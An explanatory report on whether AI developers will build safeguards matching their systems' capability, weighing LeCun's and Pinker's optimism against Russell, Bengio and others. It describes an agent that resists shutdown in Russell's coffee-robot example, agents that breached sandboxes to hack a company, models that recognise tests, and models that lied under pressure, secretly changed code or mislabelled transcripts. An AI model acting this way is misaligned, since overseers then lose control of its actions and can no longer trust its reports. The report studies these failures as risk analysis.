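# Will AI developers build safeguards that match their systems? The argument that oversight can be made reliable by design

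## What does the claim say, and what has to be true for it to hold?

Many researchers and commentators expect developers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) to build safety features and controls adequate to the capability of their systems, much as engineers did for aircraft and cars. This report calls that expectation the matching claim. Its best-known proponents include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argued for it in a 2019 public exchange, the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued for it in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019).

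Suppose a company builds an AI agent that can run a firm's computer network. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little help from people. This agent installs updates, opens and closes staff accounts, moves files and restarts servers. An agent that can do all that can also lock out the staff or wipe the backups, perhaps because it misread an instruction or an intruder gave it a false one. If the matching claim is right, the company will ship the agent with controls good enough for what it can do. They will limit what it can touch, log what it did, require a person to approve drastic steps and provide a way to stop it. If next year's version can do twice as much, the company will have controls to match that version too.

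### Terms

*Capability* means what a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done, so being able to wipe the backups counts. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend. A weak system can be badly aligned and do little harm, while a very capable one that nearly always behaves as intended can still do great damage on the rare occasions when it doesn't.

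A *safeguard* is any feature, rule or barrier meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. *Oversight* is whatever lets people see what an AI system is doing and correct or stop it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models before and after release, divides oversight into three stages in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026): auditing a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring its behaviour during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. For the network agent, that would mean trial runs on a copy of the network, a person or program watching while it works, and logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened if something goes wrong.

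The word *adequate* in the matching claim is vague. LeCun said in the 2019 exchange that there would be mistakes, as with any new technology, so it can't mean zero risk. A fair reading is that safeguards are adequate if they keep serious harm about as rare as people accept from other technology they depend on.

### How developers make a model

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. If they want a payroll program never to pay the same person twice, they write code that checks for this, and a colleague can read that code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers instead train current AI models in stages. A model is a very large network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. In *pre-training*, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions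 of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been adapted to a particular job.

*Post-training* shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on selected examples, or reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the ones they don't. They then test the model and repeat the process until the results meet the specification. Finally, they add other software around the model, such as a filter for harmful content or the tools that turn it into an agent.

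Developers make the network agent cautious about backups by rewarding cautious behaviour, which shifts the weights in some way that yields more of it, at least in the situations the developers tried. Nobody writes that caution as code, the way the payroll programmer writes the check, so there is no line to read afterwards. Bengio and colleagues note that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. But a programmer can control the software around the model directly, for example by withholding the password to the backup server.

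### Removing a hazard and guarding against it

Withholding the password is a small example of an older engineering idea called *inherently safe design*, which means removing a hazard rather than adding a device to contain it. A family with a toddler and a steep staircase can fit a stair gate or live in a bungalow. The gate works only while somebody remembers to latch it and the child can't open it. The bungalow removes the danger of the stairs without relying on a device or anyone's memory, though it doesn't remove other hazards, such as the cooker. However, the family has to choose the bungalow early, whereas it can buy a gate at any time. Chemical engineers, who have pressed this distinction since the 1970s, find the same with chemical plants, where removing a hazard is easiest at the concept stage and costs more at every later stage.

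Both approaches exist in AI. A filter that blocks a model's dangerous answers is a gate. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closer to the bungalow, since a model has trouble passing on what it never learned. In October 2026, AISI published an assessment of the second approach on open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. The approach was effective and selective, but its effects would not necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

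LeCun's version of the claim that safeguards will match their systems relies on design. In an interview with TIME (*Yann LeCun*), he proposed hard-wiring objectives into a system so that "by construction" it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. Developers who rely on added safeguards have to assume that each one will sometimes fail, and Bengio and colleagues recommend using several in layers (defence-in-depth).

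### Three strengths of the claim

A person who says "they'll build the safety in" could mean that developers will try, that they will succeed eventually, or that they will succeed before serious harm occurs. These are very different predictions, and it is easy to offer evidence for a weaker one as if it supported a stronger one.

There is good evidence that developers are trying to build safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks set out which safeguards are required at each measured level of capability. That year, several developers also released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A sceptic can accept that developers are making this effort and still doubt that the safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues find that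 safeguards have become harder to get past, but users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs.

People who expect developers to succeed eventually usually compare AI to aviation. LeCun told TIME that it took decades of fine tuning and careful engineering to make airliners as safe as they are. TIME's editors added a note to his answer saying that thousands of passengers had died during that trial and error. Both statements are true. The history of airliners is decent evidence that engineers can eventually make a dangerous machine safe, but it also suggests that people get badly hurt first.

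Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as serious harm. Aviation failed the test many times if serious harm means passengers dying, but not if it means a disaster from which society could not recover. Aviation never came near such a disaster, and engineers learned partly from its crashes. Applying the comparison to AI therefore requires a further argument that AI's early failures will also be small enough to learn from.

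The reverse inference does hold. Developers who put adequate controls in place before serious harm occurs have also succeeded eventually, and they must have tried unless they were very lucky.

### Five conditions

The strongest version, success before serious harm, needs five conditions to hold together:

- motive: developers want safety enough to pay for it;
- know-how: they can build it;
- timing: it is ready when needed;
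- verification: they can tell whether it works;
- coverage: every developer who matters does it.

Weaker versions of the claim require fewer conditions. Developers need only a motive to try, but they need every condition except timing to eventually succeed. Any one of the five conditions can fail while the other four hold, and the network agent example can illustrate how.

Suppose the company's engineers have built and tested an approval step in time for launch. Customers complain that it slows the agent down, so the company ships the product with the step switched off. The safeguard was ready, and only the motive to use it was missing. Richard Mallah, a participant in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, raised a similar worry about strong social and economic drives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Bengio and colleagues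 likewise report that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

A company may also have the will, the money and the time, but not know how to train an agent to protect backups in situations nobody thought to include in its training. There was surprising agreement about this difficulty in the 2019 exchange. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, LeCun's main opponent, thought there was no hope of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. Tony Zador, who had written the article under discussion with LeCun, agreed that alignment was not solved, and Francesca Rossi, who was more optimistic than Russell, called it a research challenge. They disagreed about whether people would solve it. Seven years later, Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques can reduce the rate of failures such as fabricated information and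 flawed code, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

For the claim to hold, a safeguard has to be ready when the system it oversees is released. LeCun himself mentioned that early cars had no seat belts, though engineers of the time could have made them. A safeguard can also arrive on time and later stop being good enough. AISI interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature, and concluded that present oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. But these techniques depend on features of those systems, such as reasoning in text that people can read. AISI judges that these features are likely to erode and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

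Verification is the easiest condition to forget. A company choosing between a good monitor and a poor one may install the poor one in good faith if both pass every test it can think of. Tests of AI also have a particular weakness, *evaluation awareness*, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. If the agent behaves well on the trial network only because it has recognised a trial, the company has learned very little about how it will behave on the live one. AISI adds that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

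Coverage can fail even if this company does everything right. Yoshua Bengio, also the first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, asked in the 2019 exchange how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly, or greedily, and let a dangerous system loose. Open-weight models make that harder to guarantee, because their developers cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and they can run on computers that nobody monitors. In 2026 AISI compared the cyber skills of open and closed models and found that two recent open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about level with leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. By that measure, roughly half a year after a careful company releases a model with controls, similar cyber skills are available without them. Whether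 that matters depends on how dangerous the skills are, but the company cannot by itself guarantee that nobody will let a dangerous system loose.

### What five good chances add up to

Some arithmetic helps here. The numbers are purely an illustration, since nobody has measured any of these chances. Give each condition a 90% chance of holding, which sounds comfortable. If the five are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about the others, the chance that all five hold is:

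0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

That is 59%, a little better than a coin toss.

It is doubtful, though, that the five conditions are independent, and the overall chance of success depends on how much their failures overlap. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding, it fails in ten of a hundred equally likely futures. If all five fail in the same ten futures, the chance of success is 90%. If the failures never overlap, they occur in fifty different futures and the chance is 50%. Partial overlap gives a chance between the two.

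If the five conditions are independent, each would need a chance of about 98% for the overall chance to reach 90%. Whether or not they are independent, the overall chance can't exceed that of the least likely condition. If coverage has a 50% chance, the overall chance is at most 50%, even if the other four conditions each have a 99% chance. Coverage itself requires every developer who matters to act responsibly. Suppose, again for illustration, that these developers are the 12 companies with safety frameworks. If each has an independent 95% chance of acting responsibly, the chance that all 12 do is about 54%. At 99% each, it is about 89%.

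Optimists expect a result near the top of the range because they think the conditions share a cause. LeCun thinks that cause is competence, since people clever enough to build such a machine will be clever enough to equip it properly. Pinker points to what he calls the culture of safety in advanced societies. He argues that over the twentieth century people came to value human life more, and that governments and engineers used accident statistics to bring in regulations, devices and design changes. He says industrial, domestic and transport death rates have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks. If he is right about the cause, it would support several conditions at once, because a society that cares about safety gives developers a motive to build safeguards, funds the know-how, insists on tests, and writes rules that bind careless developers as well as careful ones.

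This is a serious argument for positive correlation, and it makes 59% look too low as a reading of "90% each". It is weakest on timing, because accident statistics only exist after accidents have happened. Correlation also doesn't show that each condition is 90% likely. A shared cause can make the conditions less likely as well as correlated. Intense commercial competition, for example, could weaken the motive to build safeguards and leave less time to build and test them. If five perfectly correlated conditions are each 60% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 60%, almost the same as for five independent conditions at 90% each.

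## Would anyone build a powerful AI without safeguards?

LeCun made his fullest case for trusting AI developers in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It began as comments under "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he and Zador had just published in *Scientific American*. In it, they argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. LeCun's favourite counterexample is the orangutan, which is clever, not very social, and has no wish to rule anybody. If evolution can produce intelligence without that ambition, engineers presumably can too.

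Elliot Olds, one of the commenters, answered that the people who worry most about AI don't assume any such drive. Suppose someone gives an AI the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market. Shutting it down would stop it from making money, so it has a reason to resist, and more power would help it make more. Staying switched on and gaining power are *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues because they help with almost any other goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that very different goals lead to the same few instrumental goals.

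### Why leave out the brakes?

LeCun said he understood this idea perfectly well, but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives with no safeguards. An objective, here, is the measure that a system works to increase. He listed five protections:

- A robot that exists to fetch coffee has no reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee, so people can turn it off then.
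- Developers will include safeguard terms in the objective, which lower the score for harmful behaviour.
- They will keep a way to add new terms when the machine does something bad that nobody foresaw.
- Any machine, however intelligent, is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- People can build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. LeCun expected it to win every time, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

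He compared the worry about AI to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that they would, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

LeCun also thought that machines would be much easier to control than people. Parents and governments can shape a person's behaviour only from outside, through education and law. Fear of prison may stop a would-be thief from stealing, but he still wants the money. Engineers can change a machine's objective itself. LeCun added that societies have used laws for millennia to steer companies and governments, which he counts as superhuman entities, though he admitted that this occasionally fails.

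The argument is stronger than the rude remarks about stupidity suggest. The protections are of different kinds, so one mistake would not defeat them all, and developers can amend an objective, so they don't have to foresee everything. The second machine is harder to rely on. Bengio pointed out that its objective could be faulty too. When LeCun suggested using powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other AI systems, Bengio replied that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased. It is also doubtful that the specialist always wins. A cheap chess computer beats most people at chess because the rules are fixed, but a machine guarding against another has to cope with whatever the other one does.

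### Disasters that need clever fools

Pinker made a similar argument in his 2019 essay, calling the disaster scenarios "self-refuting". In one of them, an AI with the goal of making paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people. Pinker said such stories assume that designers could be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI could be brilliant enough to rearrange matter yet fail to see that nobody wanted this. He argued that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to include them. He thought people would develop real AI like any other technology, working in small steps, testing it before use and continuing to adjust it. His advice on a malevolent, tamperproof computer with power over everything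 was not to build one.

The half about the AI is weaker than it looks. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to an earlier version of the argument, which Pinker made in that 2018 book. Pinker also holds that intelligence and motivation are separate, so he sees no reason for a clever machine to want power. Aaronson noticed that these two arguments conflict. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could apply great intelligence to a goal that looks insane to people, as plenty of intelligent humans have done. It might understand exactly what its designers meant and still do something else. Pinker's point does count against the paper-clip story, in which the AI takes its instructions too literally, and today's language models are rather good at working out what a user means.

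The part of Pinker's argument about designers assumes that a disaster can happen only if they fail to test. He would be right to call designers idiotic if they skipped testing, but the verification condition can also fail when designers test diligently, and he would need a different argument for those cases.

### The turbojet

Critics sometimes ask LeCun exactly how he would make a superintelligent machine safe, but he thinks it is too early to ask. He made this point to the BBC in June 2023, around the time that *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023) reported on him from Paris. According to TechSpot, he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered because the turbojet had not been invented, yet engineers eventually made it extremely reliable. He expected AI to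 advance gradually, perhaps reaching the level of a rat's brain first, and to run in a data centre with an off switch. He also said that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it."

He told TIME that expecting disaster is like imagining that someone in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without a test flight and hope it doesn't blow up.

The turbojet analogy persuasively suggests that engineers can't finish the safety work on a machine until they know how it works. Like the airliner example, though, it doesn't show how much harm will occur before that work is done (see "How did boilers, aircraft, cars and reactors become safer?").

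The advice not to build unsafe systems works only if somebody realises that a system is unsafe, which is the verification condition, and everybody who could build it then holds back. Aaronson doubted that everybody would hold back. He observed that humans built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. Dangerous AI would be harder to contain because anyone can copy code, and a single copy might be enough. He added that if the plan is to build a good AI to stop the bad ones, the optimist's position differs little from that of people who worry about AI risk.

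A car also has no objective that working brakes get in the way of, so its designers never have to consider whether it will disconnect them. The same is true of a turbojet, but it may not be true of an AI system, and it is not true of the machine in Russell's example.

### The coffee robot

Russell described his robot as a toy *Markov decision process*, a simplified mathematical world in which an agent chooses among actions, each action leads to outcomes with fixed probabilities, and some outcomes earn a reward. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the best plan for fetching the coffee necessarily includes pressing that button, however small the risk of a shutdown. This holds even if nobody programs the robot with hatred, a wish for power or a survival instinct.

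He gave no figures, so these are invented for illustration. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. The person has a 0.1 chance of switching the robot off before it delivers. Disabling the person takes time and effort, which subtracts 0.01, but it guarantees the delivery.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person and the off switch alone | 0.9 × 1 | 0.90 |
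| Disables the person, with no safeguard | 1 − 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Disables the person, with a penalty of 0.5 | 1 − 0.01 − 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Avoids shutdown in a way nobody listed | 1 − 0.03 | 0.97 |

Without a safeguard, the robot disables the person, because doing so is worth 0.99 and leaving her alone is worth 0.90. So the developers add a penalty of 0.5 for disabling people, as LeCun says any sensible developer would. Disabling her is now worth only 0.49, so the robot leaves her alone. Any penalty above 0.09 would have been enough.

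Now suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that the person can't reach the off switch. This takes a little longer, which reduces its value by 0.03, but it carries no penalty because the developers never thought of it. Locking the door is therefore worth 0.97, so the robot does it. Even if the developers raised the penalty for disabling people from 0.5 to a million, locking the door would still be worth 0.97.

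Zador objected that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because they may retaliate. The model can include this risk, and once the expected loss from disabling the person exceeds 0.10, the robot does better to leave her alone even without a penalty. Zador also argued that we shouldn't expect an all-powerful robot to kill, because it would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that people are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

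Developers could try to penalise every way of avoiding shutdown instead of listing them one by one. That would fix the example if they could define "avoiding shutdown" well enough to cover a door the robot locks for that purpose but not one it locks for the night. LeCun didn't want to depend on a written list either. He said that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that their handlers could teach them to behave properly, much as adults teach children. This has the same know-how problem, since the lessons may not carry over to new situations.

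His remark about switching the robot off after delivery is correct for this robot, which gains nothing by staying on once the coffee has arrived. But it doesn't apply to Olds's stock-market AI, whose job never ends, or to a robot that someone wants to shut down halfway through an errand.

The example shows only that a safeguard based on a list of forbidden acts doesn't cover acts missing from the list. A system that searches for the highest score will take a better-scoring route if one remains, even if its developers mean well and the penalty for listed acts is large.

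The example does not prove that real AI systems behave like the robot, which knows every probability and always takes the action with the highest value. LeCun pointed out in 2019 that developers trained AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to it. Today's developers train models with rewards, but it doesn't follow that the finished model calculates how to earn more reward. A person who learned good manners by being given sweets can keep the manners as an adult without pursuing sweets. Experiments will have to establish whether some models come to behave like the coffee robot, and how often.

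### What happened at Facebook

Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time. In what he called the standard model of AI, developers choose a fixed objective, assume it is the right one, and build a machine to pursue it. One of his examples was social media software that chose what to show people to maximise their clicks.

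LeCun, who worked for Facebook, cited the company as an example of people fixing their mistakes. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and time spent in the app about two years earlier, and had also taken steps to limit clickbait. Russell thought this proved his own point, since Facebook had changed the objective because it was the wrong one. He said the developers had given that objective to a platform that was not especially intelligent but was extremely powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. He added that people couldn't switch the platform off because it was part of a corporation with its own fixed objective, profit. LeCun found the story unremarkable, because people in business and government change incentives when bad side effects appear.

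Both of them can cite this case as support. Facebook's engineers were able, yet they chose an objective that they later had to abandon, so capable developers can choose a bad objective. They also replaced it, as one would expect from LeCun's argument.

The repair was possible because the problem grew slowly enough for people to notice and the software couldn't resist an edit. A system like the coffee robot would have a reason to resist, because it scores every outcome by its current objective. An edit that makes delivery less likely would score as badly as a shutdown. The ability to amend objectives, which LeCun describes, is therefore most useful in systems that can't interfere with the change.

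### Negligence or difficulty?

Near the end, LeCun listed points on which he thought he and Russell might agree: nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so developers must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge, and there should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally producing a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. He had said earlier that such threats have to be explicitly designed. Russell's counterexample was climate change, which many people regard as a near-existential threat and which nobody designed. Fossil-fuel companies had pursued profit very effectively.

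Given that list, the brakes comparison seems to address a charge that Russell wasn't making. He predicted that even careful developers, if they used the standard method, would leave out something other than the brakes. That is a claim about difficulty, and LeCun conceded much of it when he agreed that designing good objectives is hard and that there would be mistakes. They disagree mainly about whether people will catch the mistakes while they are still small enough to correct.

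In his own summary, Bengio wrote that the question was whether people can handle the gap between what a machine pursues and what they want. He wasn't sure they could, though he found it reasonable to think they would in future. He also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was not. That could explain why intelligent people disagree when they look at the same odds. Most people would accept those odds for a new coffee machine but would refuse to board an aircraft with them. If failure meant the death of all eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of it would amount to about eight million deaths on average.

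In his last comment, Bengio gave a reason to doubt that corrections will always come in time. He wrote that when the agents were weak humans, a badly written law or objective did only limited, local damage. More powerful agents, he argued, can exploit its gaps more easily, and each gap does more damage, which leaves less time and warning to react. LeCun replied to such worries that AI was still nowhere near that point. He said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" until someone had the beginnings of a design for one.

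Negligence is a separate danger, which Bengio raised on its own when he asked about the one person who acts stupidly or greedily. The optimists' argument is strongest against this danger because it relies on the good sense of the people in charge.

### LeCun and Pinker in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta and chairs his own company, AMI Labs, but his view of the risk has hardly changed. While still at Meta, he said in a discussion recorded in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* that he considered large language models a dead end only for people who want to reach human-level AI. Discussing the future of science in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said he had no doubt that machines would eventually match human intelligence in every domain, but that people would still be their boss and tell them what to work on. According to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice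 for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" as well as wrong.

Autonomous systems stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any person directing the attack. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed computing environments that should have contained them. He added that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

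He may be right about the cause, but his explanation is hard to reconcile with what he argued in 2019. He said then that only stupid or incompetent people would build a powerful machine without proper safeguards, so he expected developers to include them. Now he says that leading developers built poor ones. If better engineering would have prevented the attack, the know-how existed and the developers failed to use it. That supports his belief that people *can* contain such systems but weakens his prediction that they *will*. Besides, a machine that does exactly what people asked, with consequences they didn't want, is what Russell described with the coffee robot.

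LeCun could answer that these companies have chosen the wrong kind of AI, and that his proposed design would behave differently (see "Can an AI be built so that it cannot break its constraints?"). But that defends only his design, and most of the industry is building something else. He also still compares AI with aviation. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun considers AI development safer than building jets, as long as people set appropriate safety standards. LeCun also said that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear and take over.

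Pinker has moved further, though not on extinction. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, including the paper-clip scenario. However, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

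In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander challenged Pinker over his misjudgement of AI capability. In 2022, language models still failed at sums such as two trophies plus one, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 did the sum easily. The misjudgement matters for safeguards because anyone who expects slow progress will also expect plenty of time to build them. It doesn't show that Pinker is wrong about extinction, to which Alexander himself gives a probability of between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026) replied in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which he remained sceptical and distinguished AI safety from AI doom. A few days later, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast with the sceptic Michael Shermer (2026), he questioned where the precise-sounding estimates of extinction come from.

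For the matching claim, his admission about reckless releases matters more than his view of extinction. In 2019 he thought it absurd that people gifted enough to build a powerful AI would be careless with it. He now accepts that some very gifted companies have been careless, though launching a product hastily is far less reckless than giving a machine control of the universe. In 2019 he also described testing and adjustment as what technology developers do, whereas in 2026 he recommends independent oversight and accountability, which people mostly ask for when they don't trust developers to manage on their own.

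## Does making AI more useful also make it safer?

Even a reckless developer wants to sell its product, and an AI that ignores instructions is hard to sell. This suggests a version of the matching claim that doesn't require developers to be especially careful. They would make a system controllable in order to make it useful, and safety would be a by-product.

### One job or two

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments about AI risk with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Those arguments tend to assume that engineers will first build a powerful mind and then give it a goal, which turns out to be slightly wrong. Garfinkel doubted that development would go like that, because the work that gives a system its abilities also shapes what it uses them for.

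Suppose someone asks the network agent to free up disk space and it deletes the backups. In the classic picture, this is a capable agent with a faulty goal. To the company, it can't do its job yet, and few customers will pay for it until the engineers have taught it which files matter. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may be a real example (see "Will companies pay for safety while they compete?").

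Pinker's claim that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence leads to the same conclusion. One of his examples is an AI that floods a town because its goal is to keep the water behind a dam at a set level. He thinks such a system isn't intelligent enough to run a dam.

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reported this estimate in his reply, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Belrose and Pope argue partly that human values are easy to learn and to build into decisions, while destroying civilisation is very hard, so an AI would become aligned well before it became that dangerous. They also call AIs *white boxes*, meaning that developers can adjust every weight in a model during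 training. Nobody can do that to a human brain. Developers can also run many controlled experiments on the same model, which parents can't do with a child.

If this argument is right, it helps with most of the five conditions at once. Developers would build the safeguard for ordinary profit, using the know-how they need to build a good product, and it would be ready on time because the product couldn't launch without it. Careless developers would have to do the work too. The argument looks weakest on verification, since customers can only refuse to pay for failings they notice.

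### Knowing what people want and doing it

Understanding what people want is a different ability from acting on it, and the dam example conflates the two. A good fraudster, for instance, understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge to cheat them. Aaronson's objection to Pinker applies here too, since an AI could work out that nobody wants the town flooded and flood it anyway if training had left it with the water level as its main goal.

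Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, made this objection to Belrose and Pope in *Quick takes on AI is easy to control*. He expects an AI to predict easily what people want, but to care about other things that match those wants during training and diverge from them once the AI is more capable and its circumstances have changed. He compares this to birth control. Natural selection favoured people whose behaviour spread their genes, partly by making sex enjoyable. People now understand how genes spread, but they use contraception anyway because they never cared about spreading genes for its own sake.

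The comparison is weak at a point Belrose and Pope would press, because natural selection could not look for a mismatch and correct it, whereas developers can test a model and promptly adjust its weights if they dislike the results. However, developers can only correct behaviour that they observe and can judge. Soares doubts that people will keep giving as much feedback as they do now once AIs take on higher-level work. A commenter on Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* described how present methods could work well and then stop working. In this scenario, every AI smarter than humans would behave until it reached tasks that humans can hardly oversee, and then turn on them. The commenter still thought it valuable to control weaker systems, because people can get a lot of useful work out of them, perhaps including safety research, but expected that developers would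 eventually need a method that works on stronger ones. A second commenter agreed and saw reasonable hope of extending alignment step by step as systems grow smarter, but without a concrete proposal for doing so, did not accept that the risk of failure was below 1%.

Ordinary reliability is also different from good conduct under pressure or when nobody is watching. A cashier whose till balances every night is reliable, but that is little evidence of whether he would steal from an open safe. Customers test an AI's reliability thousands of times a day, which gives companies a strong reason to improve it. But customers seldom find out what the AI does when it would have to break a rule to finish a task.

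### What safety tests measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on safety tests follow general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the researchers could condense the 12 results into a single number. They put the results in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they calculated

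capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

where PC₁, the first principal component, is the set of weights on the 12 benchmarks that spreads the models out the most. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 100% when the two orders are identical, around zero when they are unrelated, and −100% when they are reversed. They counted anything under 40% as low.

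Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. MT-Bench's correlation with capability was also higher than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, which was 67.5%. The amount of computing used in training predicted the scores about as well, with correlations of 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

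Belrose and Pope could take these figures as good news, since people also preferred the more capable models. Ren and colleagues took them as a warning that such benchmarks largely measure capability, so a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. The warning seems more accurate for these two tests. People prefer better answers and more capable models give them, but neither test includes situations where helping the user conflicts with behaving well. Many other safety benchmarks, though not all, also correlated with capability, and the researchers found it hard to predict which would. They also pointed out that a more capable system may cause fewer accidents and still do more harm when people use it maliciously.

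The models in that study, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are now old. Newer evidence comes from *system cards*, developers' reports of their models' test results. This evidence is weaker in one way, because developers are evaluating their own models, but it covers agents as well as chat.

Anthropic compares each of its Claude models with earlier ones, and some of the results are what the by-product argument predicts. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. There are exceptions. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than the older Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 behaved better than Mythos 5 in the company's automated tests, and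 slightly better than Mythos 5.1, which came out in September.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also gives an unusually clear example of reliability improving while conduct worsened. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or claim to have finished work it hadn't done, all faults that paying customers soon notice. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When instructed to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless.

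Simulations can apply far more pressure than ordinary use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models in charge of tasks in invented high-stakes settings, and report cases in which the models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers chose these cases because something went wrong, so they don't show how common such behaviour is, only that models good enough to sell can still behave in these ways.

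### Better behaved and riskier

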